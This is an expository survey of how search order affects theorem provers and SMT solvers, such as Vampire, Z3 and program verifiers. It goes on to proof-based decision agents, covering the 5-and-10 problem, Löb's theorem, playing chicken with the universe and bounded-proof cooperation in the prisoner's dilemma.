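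Vampire's run times on one TPTP problem showed why restarting a search can save time. At some age-weight ratios, it either found a proof quickly or took far longer, with almost no run times in between. An attempt that hadn't succeeded early would probably take a long time, while a new one might finish quickly. But restarts can't help with a problem that takes 10 seconds in any search order, and a prover that always restarted after 3 seconds would never solve it. The usual solution is to let some attempts run longer.

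Restarts are also standard in SAT solvers, which look for values of the variables that make a formula of "and", "or" and "not" true. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule (2019) list rapid restarts among the changes that made these solvers more robust, along with remembering the last value tried for each variable. In their tests, scrambling a formula (reordering and relabelling it) still had a substantial effect on how individual solvers performed, but surprisingly little effect on their ranking. Each of the top solvers could solve more competition problems after a suitable scrambling of the whole set. They conclude that anyone proposing a new technique should show that it helps more than scrambling does.

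### Learning a better order

Developers can also use machine learning to find a better search order. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026), Chvalovský, Suda and Urban replaced Vampire's age and weight queues with a single queue that a neural network sorts. They trained the network on Vampire's successful searches to score clauses that ended up in proofs better than those that did not.

Vampire had about 12 seconds per problem and was tested on problems that the network had not seen in training. On 5,000 problems from Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, the number solved rose from 1,543 to 3,101. The number rose by 94 percent on problems from the proof assistant Coq and by 25 percent on problems from Isabelle, another proof assistant. Vampire used the same rules of inference as before, so it could already derive the additional proofs, but its old search order did not reach them in time.

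A search order that worked well for one kind of problem often worked badly for another. Networks trained on one collection generally did worse on the others than Vampire's ordinary rule. Training a single network on all four collections almost closed this gap. The learned order also helped less when Vampire could already run many strategies. Adding it to a large set of strategies increased problems solved by 12.2 percent at a limit of about 10 seconds, but by only 4.1 percent overall.

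### How program verifiers use solvers

Order effects have practical consequences in program verification, where a programmer specifies what a piece of code must do and a tool tries to prove that it does. Verification tools such as Dafny and Verus rely on an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together and has built-in support for arithmetic and common data structures. The tool gives the solver a description of the code and the claim that the code violates its specification. If the solver returns "unsat", the statements contradict each other, so the code meets its specification. If the solver stops without deciding, it returns "unknown".

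*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that goes through a list and keeps track of the largest number so far. The function has about a dozen lines, but the query Verus generates to check one step of it has about 6,000, because Verus includes many general facts about lists and other structures. The solver has to work out which of these facts to apply to which objects.

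Small changes to a query can make a solver fail where it succeeded before. Users call this instability. A proof can stop working, for example, because a programmer renamed a variable. In *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who use or develop solvers and ranked more than 100 issues by how often they came up. Instability came second, after the wish for better explanations of failure.

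Amrollahi and colleagues trace much of the problem to ties. When two choices score equally under a solver's rules, the solver typically takes the one that appears first in the query. Moving a function to another place in the file can change which one comes first, and so change the course of the solver's search.

### One query, two answers

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, identified a cause of instability that has nothing to do with running out of time. Their example starts with three statements about a function f:

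- Rule A: f(x+1) > f(x) for every x.
- f(0) > 0.
- f(3) < 0.

These contradict each other, because Rule A gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0. To find the contradiction, the solver must apply Rule A with x equal to 0, 1 and 2. It searches for terms of the form f(something) and applies the rule to each one it finds. Applying the rule to f(0) produces f(1), applying it to f(1) produces f(2), and so on.

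If the third statement were missing, there would be no contradiction, and the solver could keep producing terms forever. Solvers therefore limit the depth of such chains. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and when a rule applied to one term creates another, the new term's depth is 1 greater. With a limit of 3, the solver can complete the proof above.

Suppose the query also contains Rule B, which states that f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x) for every x. Each use of Rule B creates two new terms, and the rule applies to both, so the number of terms can double at every level. To limit this growth, the user gives Rule B a weight of 3, so each use adds 3 to the depth instead of 1.

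The solver can now reach f(2) by two routes. Applying Rule A twice gives f(2) a depth of 2, while applying Rule B once to f(0) gives it a depth of 3. To complete the proof, the solver has to apply Rule A to f(2), which adds 1 to the depth. If it recorded f(2) at depth 2, this step has depth 3, which the limit allows, and the solver returns "unsat". If it recorded f(2) at depth 3, the step would have depth 4, so the solver blocks it and returns "unknown".

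Running the solver longer would not help, because it stops when it has no permitted steps left. Raising the depth limit to 4 would fix this query, but it would also allow many more useless steps in other queries, and the same ambiguity could arise at the new limit. Weights are not the only cause. In another example by Cebeci and colleagues, the solver learns that two terms are equal and then uses only one of them. If it keeps the deeper one, it reaches the limit too soon.

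### The repair in Z3

The solver in this example is not confluent, because the order of its steps changes which results it can still reach. Cebeci and colleagues define confluence using Obs(σ), the set of all combinations of equalities and rule applications that the solver could still encounter from state σ if it may backtrack at any point. A solver with starting state σ₀ is confluent if Obs(σ) = Obs(σ₀) for every state σ it can reach. In the example, recording f(2) at depth 3 removes the final step of the proof from the set of combinations the solver can still encounter.

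If some sequence of steps would lead a confluent solver to answer "unsat", it can still reach the contradictions it needs whatever steps it takes first. It therefore never ends its search with "unknown" on such a query, although it can still run out of time.

The fix is to define a term's depth as the smallest depth at which any route reaches it. If the solver first reaches f(2) by Rule B and later by Rule A, it lowers the recorded depth from 3 to 2. Terms that apply the same function to equal inputs must be equal, so they share the lowest depth among them. When the solver backtracks, it keeps any lower depths it has found so that it doesn't have to find them again.

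Cebeci and colleagues built the repair into Z3, a widely used solver, which has included it since version 5.0. They tested it on 55 queries from Mariposa, a tool and benchmark for measuring instability. The queries had been selected because they were unstable. They ran each query in its original form and in 99 variants with the statements shuffled, the names changed or a different random seed, for a total of 5,500 runs of up to 60 seconds each.

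Of the 55 queries, 27 received "unsat" for some variants and "unknown" for others before the repair, and only 4 did afterwards. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. When a term's depth changes, Z3 does not always update the terms it derived from that term. The theory does not allow this shortcut, which may explain some of the remaining cases.

The repair removed most of one kind of order effect but barely reduced truncation. Timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, and almost a third of the runs still ended without an answer. Making the repair efficient also took some engineering. An early version searched all the equal terms every time it needed a depth, and it had 32 percent more timeouts than the unrepaired solver.

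### How common instability is

In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured how much run times depend on order alone. They shuffled the statements in queries from two kinds of program analysis and a solver competition to produce 60,000 versions. They then ran Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on them with a 20-minute limit.

They counted a query as unstable if the solver finished every version but the standard deviation of the run times was at least as large as their mean, or if the solver timed out on some versions and its success rate was clearly between 5 and 95 percent. Between 0 and 9 percent of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among hard queries, which at least one of the solvers had failed to finish in time, 1 to 29 percent were unstable.

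Among queries that a solver always finished, those with longer average solving times also varied more in solving time, even relative to that average. Instability is therefore most likely where a verifier already has trouble. A good order can also save a lot of time. One query took almost 16 minutes in its original order and almost no time in its best reordering.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried to remove the effect of order by sorting and renaming the statements into a standard form before passing them to the solver. If every version of a query led to the same form, the solver would treat them all the same way. Doing this perfectly is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks have the same structure, which had no known fast general method when they wrote. Their approximate version reduced the variation with little overhead. But a standard order is not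 necessarily a good one, so a solver could now fail consistently on a query it used to solve half the time.

*Sundance*, a new solver for program verification, takes a more limited approach. It works in rounds, and in each round it finds all the places where its rules apply before adding any of the results. The matches in a round therefore cannot depend on the order in which the solver adds those results. Shah and colleagues found that this increased the number of queries solved by 0.6 percent, but they still describe instability as a major challenge.

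Programmers adapt to the solver they have. Z3 solved 99.8 percent of the Verus queries in tests by Shah and colleagues, who note that the queries come from projects already verified with Z3. If Z3 had failed on a query, the developer would have rewritten the code or the proof until Z3 succeeded. The way a solver searches can therefore influence the code people write.

### "Proved" and "not found"

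None of these order effects leads a prover to a false theorem. A prover is sound if everything it proves follows from the assumptions, and soundness does not depend on the order in which the prover takes its steps. A different order can make it find another proof, take longer or find nothing. In the example with f(2), "unsat" is correct, and "unknown" is uninformative but not wrong.

This guarantee holds only if the program has no relevant bugs. At the 1999 world championship for theorem provers, Vampire came second to E-SETHEO, which the organisers later disqualified because one of its components was unsound. A separate program can guard against such errors by checking each proof. *Sundance* produces a checkable proof with every "unsat", and in its tests the checker confirmed all but one, on which it ran out of time. But producing proofs can take a lot of computing time. Z3 solved 98 percent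 of the Dafny queries within a minute when it didn't have to produce proofs, and 66.5 percent when it did. Shah and colleagues note that program verifiers do not check solvers' proofs in practice.

The assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case every conjecture follows from them, including false ones. Vampire gives a separate message when it detects this.

A failed search carries no such guarantee. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it can take to prove a statement false after a search for its proof fails. The project's members took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, and asked of every pair whether the first law implies the second. The answer was yes for 37 percent of the about 22 million pairs, and automatic provers could supply the proofs. For each of the rest, the members required a refutation, such as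 an example that obeys one law and breaks the other, rather than treating the provers' failure as enough. They had the proof assistant Lean check every result. The hardest refutation took several months.

The project also asked which implications hold when the laws apply only to finite systems. There it found neither a proof nor a counterexample for one implication and its mirror image. Bolan and colleagues suspect that the implication is false but list it as open.

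People and programs sometimes have to act before they have settled a question. Suppose a company uses a prover to check whether a change to its access rules would let outsiders read private files. A cautious system approves the change only if it finds a proof that the files stay private. A permissive system approves it unless it finds a proof that they would leak. If both provers run out of time on a harmful change, the cautious system blocks it and the permissive one approves it. Reordering the rules could let the permissive system find the missing proof and block the change, even though the change is the same. The cautious system can never approve a harmful change for lack of time, but it may block a harmless one that staff need for their work, which it might have approved had the rules been in a different order. An agent that chooses its actions by searching for proofs also needs a default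 for when it finds none.

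## Agents that act on the proofs they find

When a program proves theorems about its own actions and then acts on them, its search order can affect which statements about it are true, because the proof it finds first can determine what it does. An ordinary theorem prover's search order cannot change whether its conjecture is true.

### Choosing an action by proof

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev studied agents that act on the proofs they find as a precise version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The theory is meant for situations where the world responds to how an agent decides as well as to what it physically does. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a second box only if it expected the agent to leave the first. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes a version in which the predictor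 runs the agent's program to see what it will do.

Slepnev's agent has its own source code and that of its world. For each action a, it looks for a proof of "if I do a, my utility is u" for some number u, then takes the action with the highest proved utility. In Newcomb's problem, the code implies that taking only the second box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, so the agent should take only the second. The agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor contains a copy of it because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a proof about the whole world takes any copies into account.

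The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers. Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that immediately reports whether PA proves a given statement. An agent with this oracle has no computing limit, so if search order still affects its choice, the cause is not that the search was cut short.

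If PA proves that the agent will not do a, it also proves "if I do a, my utility is 0" and "if I do a, my utility is one million", because an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Such statements, called spurious counterfactuals, are dangerous because they are true but give no information about what the action would lead to.

### Löb's theorem and the 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the bill it takes and U the number of dollars it gets. The agent should take the $10, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 can lead it to take the $5.

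Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Writing □P for "P is provable in PA", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only for the statements P that it proves anyway.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how an agent could use the theorem to talk itself out of the $10. In slightly condensed form, PA proves each of these lines:

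1. A = 5 → U = 5. (This follows from the code of the universe.)
2. □(A = 5 → U = 5). (PA can verify its own proof of line 1.)
3. The agent finds the proof of A = 5 → U = 5. (*)
4. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10). (The agent takes only one bill.)
5. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0). (The condition A = 10 would be provably false.)
6. □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0. (*)
7. □(A = 5) → A = 5. (The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.)
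8. A = 5. (This follows from line 7 by Löb's theorem.)

Since PA proves only true statements, the agent really does take the $5.

The steps marked with a star require the agent to know its own search order. Line 5 establishes only that a proof of A = 10 → U = 0 would exist. To reach line 6, the agent must also know that it would find this proof before any proof that gives the $10 another value. Not every agent can take the starred steps, because if they were always available, the same argument with the bills exchanged would prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

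Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example with a time limit instead of an oracle. Their agent looks for a proof that the $5 leads to more money than the $10. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. With no time to search, it would take the $10 by default. With enough time, it always finds a spurious proof and takes the $5, so here a larger budget makes the choice worse. (The argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

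That agent treats the two bills differently, since it needs a proof only to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant therefore also consider an agent that searches for proofs about both bills, starting with the shortest, and acts on whichever it finds first. This agent takes the $10 because the genuine proofs are very short. But if the universe is a more complicated program that pays out the same amounts, the genuine proofs become longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a spurious proof first.

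### How the search order determines the choice

Benson-Tilsen worked out what an agent with an oracle does when it knows its own search order. The agent numbers its actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and has an ordered list of possible utilities for each one. For each action, it goes down the list, asking the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that utility, and records the first utility for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, choosing the higher-numbered action in a tie. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the universe is transparent, meaning that PA can prove what each action really leads to.

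For each action aᵢ, the agent always records either the first utility it tries, fᵢ, or the true utility, uᵢ. Suppose it recorded some other utility. PA would then prove both that aᵢ leads to that utility and that it leads to uᵢ, which is possible only if PA proves that the agent does not take aᵢ. But in that case PA also proves that aᵢ leads to fᵢ, so the agent would have stopped at fᵢ.

The theorem uses three definitions, in which the higher-numbered action wins any tie:

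- aₖ is above aᵢ if uₖ beats uᵢ.
- aₖ dominates aᵢ if uₖ and fₖ both beat fᵢ.
- aₖ is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen proved that there is always exactly one safe action, and that the agent takes it.

In the 5-and-10 problem, let a₁ be taking the $5 and a₂ taking the $10. Since a₂ has the higher utility, a₁ is safe only if it dominates a₂, which requires 5 > f₂ and f₁ > f₂. The agent therefore takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it tries for the $10 is less than both 5 and the first utility it tries for the $5.

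| First tried for the $5 | First tried for the $10 | Recorded for the $5 | Recorded for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $10 |

The agent records a spurious value in every row, but only the one in the first row does harm. In the second row, PA proves that the agent will not take the $5, so the agent records 0 for it and takes the $10. This success depends on ties going to the $10. If they went to the $5, trying 0 first for both bills would make the agent take the $5. Trying 10 first for both would still make it take the $10, because 5 does not beat 10.

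### Playing chicken with the universe

The strategy in the last row can be extended to problems with no highest possible utility. Suppose the first entry on every list is ∞, a value greater than any real utility. If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, the agent would record ∞ for that action and then choose an action with ∞ recorded. PA would then have proved that the chosen action leads to an impossible utility, which is false. Since PA proves only truths, it never rules out any action, and every utility the agent records is correct.

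Vladimir Nesov had already found a more direct way to get this result, with the rule "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent first applies this rule, known as playing chicken with the universe. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. It never has to do this, because doing so would make a theorem of PA false.

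Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available outcome. The claim covers only agents of this design, and the guarantee must hold whatever the true payoffs are. Suppose an agent starts some of its lists with ordinary numbers, and aᵢ is the action with the lowest first entry, fᵢ. If any other action is worth more than fᵢ, it dominates aᵢ, so the agent will never take aᵢ, even if aᵢ is worth a million times more. This argument works only if utilities have no upper limit. If the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, an agent with two actions can guarantee the best outcome without playing chicken, by trying 10 first for a₁ and 5 first for a₂.

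The paper's author later published a more general result and said it made the paper obsolete. The result applies to any agent that always reaches a decision and learns about its world only by asking an oracle which utilities follow from which actions, though it may use the answers in any way. If such an agent gets the best outcome in every simple universe, with no limit on utilities, it must in effect play chicken with each action in turn and then take the one with the highest proved utility. If it did not play chicken with some action, PA could prove this and, by Löb's theorem, could also prove that the agent will not take that action. The agent would then fail in a universe where that action has the highest utility.

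### What the rule costs

By playing chicken, an agent deliberately prevents itself from predicting its own decision. Benson-Tilsen calls this unappealing and says it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep playing chicken.

The rule can also lose money when the payoff depends on what is provable. Suppose option 1 pays $20, unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays nothing. Option 2 always pays $10. A program that always took option 1 would get $20. But PA proves, by another argument from Löb's theorem, that the chicken-playing agent takes option 1 only if PA proves that it does not. PA therefore also proves that the agent gets nothing if it takes option 1, so the agent takes option 2 and gets $10.

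*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that spurious counterfactuals can return through facts that are merely linked to the choice. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. A brain scan might then prove that the agent will picture only 5, without first proving anything about which bill it will take. Since taking the $10 would require picturing 10, anything follows from the assumption that the agent takes the $10. This objection seems to fail against an agent with an oracle, because the same facts prove that the agent will not take the $10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. But an agent that could check only some proofs might miss this one.

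Most realistic agents reason with probabilities, and they face the same problem in another form. An agent that is certain it will not take the $10 cannot calculate the expected result of taking it, because the calculation divides zero by zero. The obvious equivalent of playing chicken is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen notes, however, that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

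A little uncertainty about its own action often does not help the agent either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will turn left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can calculate what to expect from turning right, but it expects the behaviour of a damaged machine. If it always turns left for that reason, it has made the same kind of mistake.

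The agent could instead try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This often works, but an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might get away with a rare random theft, but the interviewer would never hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

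### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that needs no separate chicken rule. It starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. If no action passes this check, the agent moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. It takes the first action that passes.

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It gets 3 if it defects while the copy cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only the copy defects. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, since the copy always does the same as the agent. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

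This is first-hit acceptance, but the search order makes it harmless. If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would stop its search at the best outcome. The agent could not then take the action PA had ruled out, since that would make PA wrong. It would have to take another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and would get that outcome. A spurious proof can therefore appear only when the agent is already getting the best result. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that this version and the chicken-playing one should both perform optimally on a broad class of problems, given a strong enough axiom about consistency.

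The same search can go wrong when it evaluates another agent's options. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. PA easily proves that the program does not choose Medium, and so also proves "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3". A search that considers Medium before High will recommend Medium. *A different angle on UDT* explains that the agent avoids this mistake about itself because predicting its own choice would require knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. A version of the search that used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than PA, would give bad advice to an agent that used PA.

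### Misled by valid proofs

An agent might leave the search to a separate program and only check the proofs it receives. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that checking the proofs is not enough to protect the agent. In the example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. If the agent receives a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do itself.

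Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". A malicious searcher goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and hands it to the agent. If X is provable, the searcher will find a proof, and the agent will accept it and take action 1. X is then true, because the agent gets 5 and the second half of X holds when its condition is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The searcher therefore finds a valid proof of X, and the agent gives up half the money by acting on it.

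The searcher causes the bad choice only by skipping every honest proof. A well-meant search order could have the same effect by accident. If the universe runs a long calculation before paying the 10, the honest proof that this option is best has to work through the calculation. The spurious proof can ignore it, because the agent never takes that option. A searcher that starts with actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

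### Agents without an oracle

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate agents with halting oracles into provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what is provable. No one can build such an agent, but after the translation a program can, at least in principle, determine what it would choose.

The oracle also makes it easier for the agent to mislead itself. With an oracle, the agent will find a proof whenever one exists, so the only order it has to know is the order of its own questions. An ordinary prover has to search for each proof and may be unable to predict which one it will reach first. If it can't, the starred steps in the 5-and-10 derivation fail. This ignorance might protect the agent, but relying on it would be risky, since Demski and Garrabrant's agent with a time limit still takes the $5.

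*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes a version of the chicken rule that needs no oracle. Suppose the agent searches proofs in order of length, and the genuine proofs about its actions are at most L steps long. If a spurious proof about some action were also that short, combining it with the genuine one would give a proof, slightly longer than 2L steps, that the agent will not take that action. So the agent first checks all proofs up to that length and takes any action that one of them rules out. If its axioms prove only truths, no spurious proof is then short enough to interfere.

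This check takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so doubling the length roughly squares the number. The designer also has to know L in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that L might depend on how far the agent checks, since that limit is part of the agent's code. In Newcomb's problem, L does not depend on the limit, because the honest proofs work for any agent and never refer to this agent's code.

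Demski and Garrabrant use the 5-and-10 problem to show that no one has a satisfactory account of what "if I did this instead" means for an agent that can reason about itself, not to forecast how intelligent machines will fail. The examples so far are unusually simple, because PA can prove what each action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein warn that such proofs may not exist when the world contains other agents that are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

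## Agents with limited proof length reasoning about each other

Suppose that before acting, two agents each search for a proof of what the other will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that both searches can succeed if the agents can search through long enough proofs, even though each search depends on the result of the other. When both succeed, the agents can end up better or worse off.

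Their agents are programs that read each other's source code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once. As in the earlier example, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### Two programs with opposite defaults

CUPOD(k) ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC(k) ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, and DUPOC never cooperates with one that defects.

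A larger budget helps CUPOD against a program that always defects. No proof that the program defects fits into 10 characters, so CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0. A billion characters are more than enough for a proof, so CUPOD(10^9) defects and gets 1.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95 percent expected both searches to run out and both programs to defect.

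### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, from Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some point,

□ₖp(k) → p(k).

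Then there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it.

For two copies of DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The system can prove this from the program's code, so the theorem applies, and both copies cooperate when k is large. For two copies of CUPOD, let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". The same argument shows that both defect.

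The proof of the theorem uses a statement ψ(k) that refers to itself: "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)". (Other lengths would also work.) For large k, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters.
2. The system can check that proof, and so prove that it exists, in far fewer than k characters.
3. Combining ψ(k) with the fact that its condition holds gives a proof of p(k), still in fewer than k characters.
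4. Since □ₖp(k) → p(k), it follows that p(k) is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself, so the system has now proved ψ(k).
6. That proof covers all large k at once. Applying it to one particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so the result fits into √k characters. The condition of ψ(k) therefore holds, and p(k) follows.

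Steps 2, 3 and 6 work only if k is large enough for these proofs. If k is too small for any proof, each program falls back on its default, and the outcomes reverse.

| Pairing | k too small for any proof | Large k |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both defect (1 each) | Both cooperate (2 each) |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both cooperate (2 each) | Both defect (1 each) |

A larger budget thus leaves two CUPODs worse off, even though everything they prove is true. By analogy, Critch and colleagues suggest that an organisation should consider replacing CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones before it reveals its inner workings.

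The order in which the programs examine proofs does not affect these results, because each program checks every string of up to k characters if it has to. The order does affect the running time, since an alphabetical search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, while a program that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. If the programs had a time limit instead of a length limit, the search order could determine whether they cooperate.

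Critch and colleagues assumed that the number of characters needed to check a proof inside the system grows only in proportion to the proof's length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption for one proof system. They proved a weaker limit on the number of characters needed, showed that this limit is enough for the theorem, and verified the whole argument in Lean.

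Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one program's code could make both defect. Critch proved that two programs with different code and different budgets will cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each must also allow itself longer proofs for opponents with longer code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes another approach, in which each program runs its opponent's code and responds to the result. To keep the two from simulating each other forever, each program occasionally acts without running a simulation.

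### Pairings the theorem left open

Critch and colleagues could not settle three pairings, including DUPOC against CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for every k in their proof system, which treats the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" identically. Swapping the two symbols throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which DUPOC searches for, into a proof that DUPOC defects, which CUPOD searches for, and vice versa. So either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so both proved statements would be false. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and gets 3 while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

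Critch and colleagues considered this argument but pointed out that a proof system need not treat the two actions alike. The result therefore doesn't automatically carry over to other systems.

The other two pairings involve programs that look for proofs of if-then statements. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent. Critch and colleagues had written, as an easy example, that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID finds a proof of its if-then statement, it defects, so the condition "I cooperate" is false and the statement is true. This holds whatever the opponent does, so by the bounded Löb theorem DIMCID finds a proof. The if-then statement is a spurious counterfactual like those in the 5-and-10 problem. The result also implies that DUPOC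 and DIMCID defect against each other when k is large.

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The outcome when it plays CUPOD is still an open question. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If only CUPOD finds a proof, both defect. If neither does, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Reasoning between agents with limited proof length is difficult because one program may have to prove that another program's search will fail, and such a proof can be longer than any the failed search examined. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of something false, so it defects. If a proof of at most k characters could always show what a program does after a search of up to k characters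 fails, this program would have a short enough proof that it defects. It would find that proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction.

No one knows how much longer such proofs must be in general. Duclaux and colleagues studied 78 pairings among twelve programs and settled 69. The other nine depend on how long a proof the system needs to show that no proof of up to n characters leads to a contradiction, which is an open question.

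### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also lose money by having more computing power than the agent it faces. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can work out what the agent will do. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can run the predictor's program and find out whether the second box contains the $1,000,000. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more than taking only the second, so it takes both. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that could not simulate the predictor might have taken only the second box and got $1,000,000.

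*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves a version of this result. The predictor searches proofs of limited length in ZFC set theory, and the agent searches proofs of any length in the weaker Peano arithmetic (PA). The agent searches from the best outcome down, starting with $1,001,000. If the predictor has filled the box, a PA proof can show this by listing every step of the predictor's program, so the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it still takes both. There is a short ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

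If the agent and the predictor swap proof systems and length limits, the agent takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. It then has the shorter search but the stronger axioms, so the result depends on more than computing power. A commenter noted that in the losing case the agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably reasonable. They still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking only the second box leads to $0 rather than $1,000,000.

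### Logical time

In the losing case, the agent treats the predictor's choice as a settled fact, although the predictor chose by reasoning about the agent. Demski's *Logical Time* describes such situations informally by calling one computation logically later than another if it depends on the other's result. A chess player who imagines a line of play, sees that it loses and chooses a different move is logically later than the imagined game. In a simple model, a theorem prover works through all theorems in some order, such as by proof length, and a fact's logical time is when the prover reaches it.

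An agent that predicts another is trying to be logically later than the one it predicts. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent and the predictor are each later in a different way, because the agent can search longer proofs and the predictor has stronger axioms. Demski presents the idea of being logically later as an aid to intuition and discourages attempts to define it formally.

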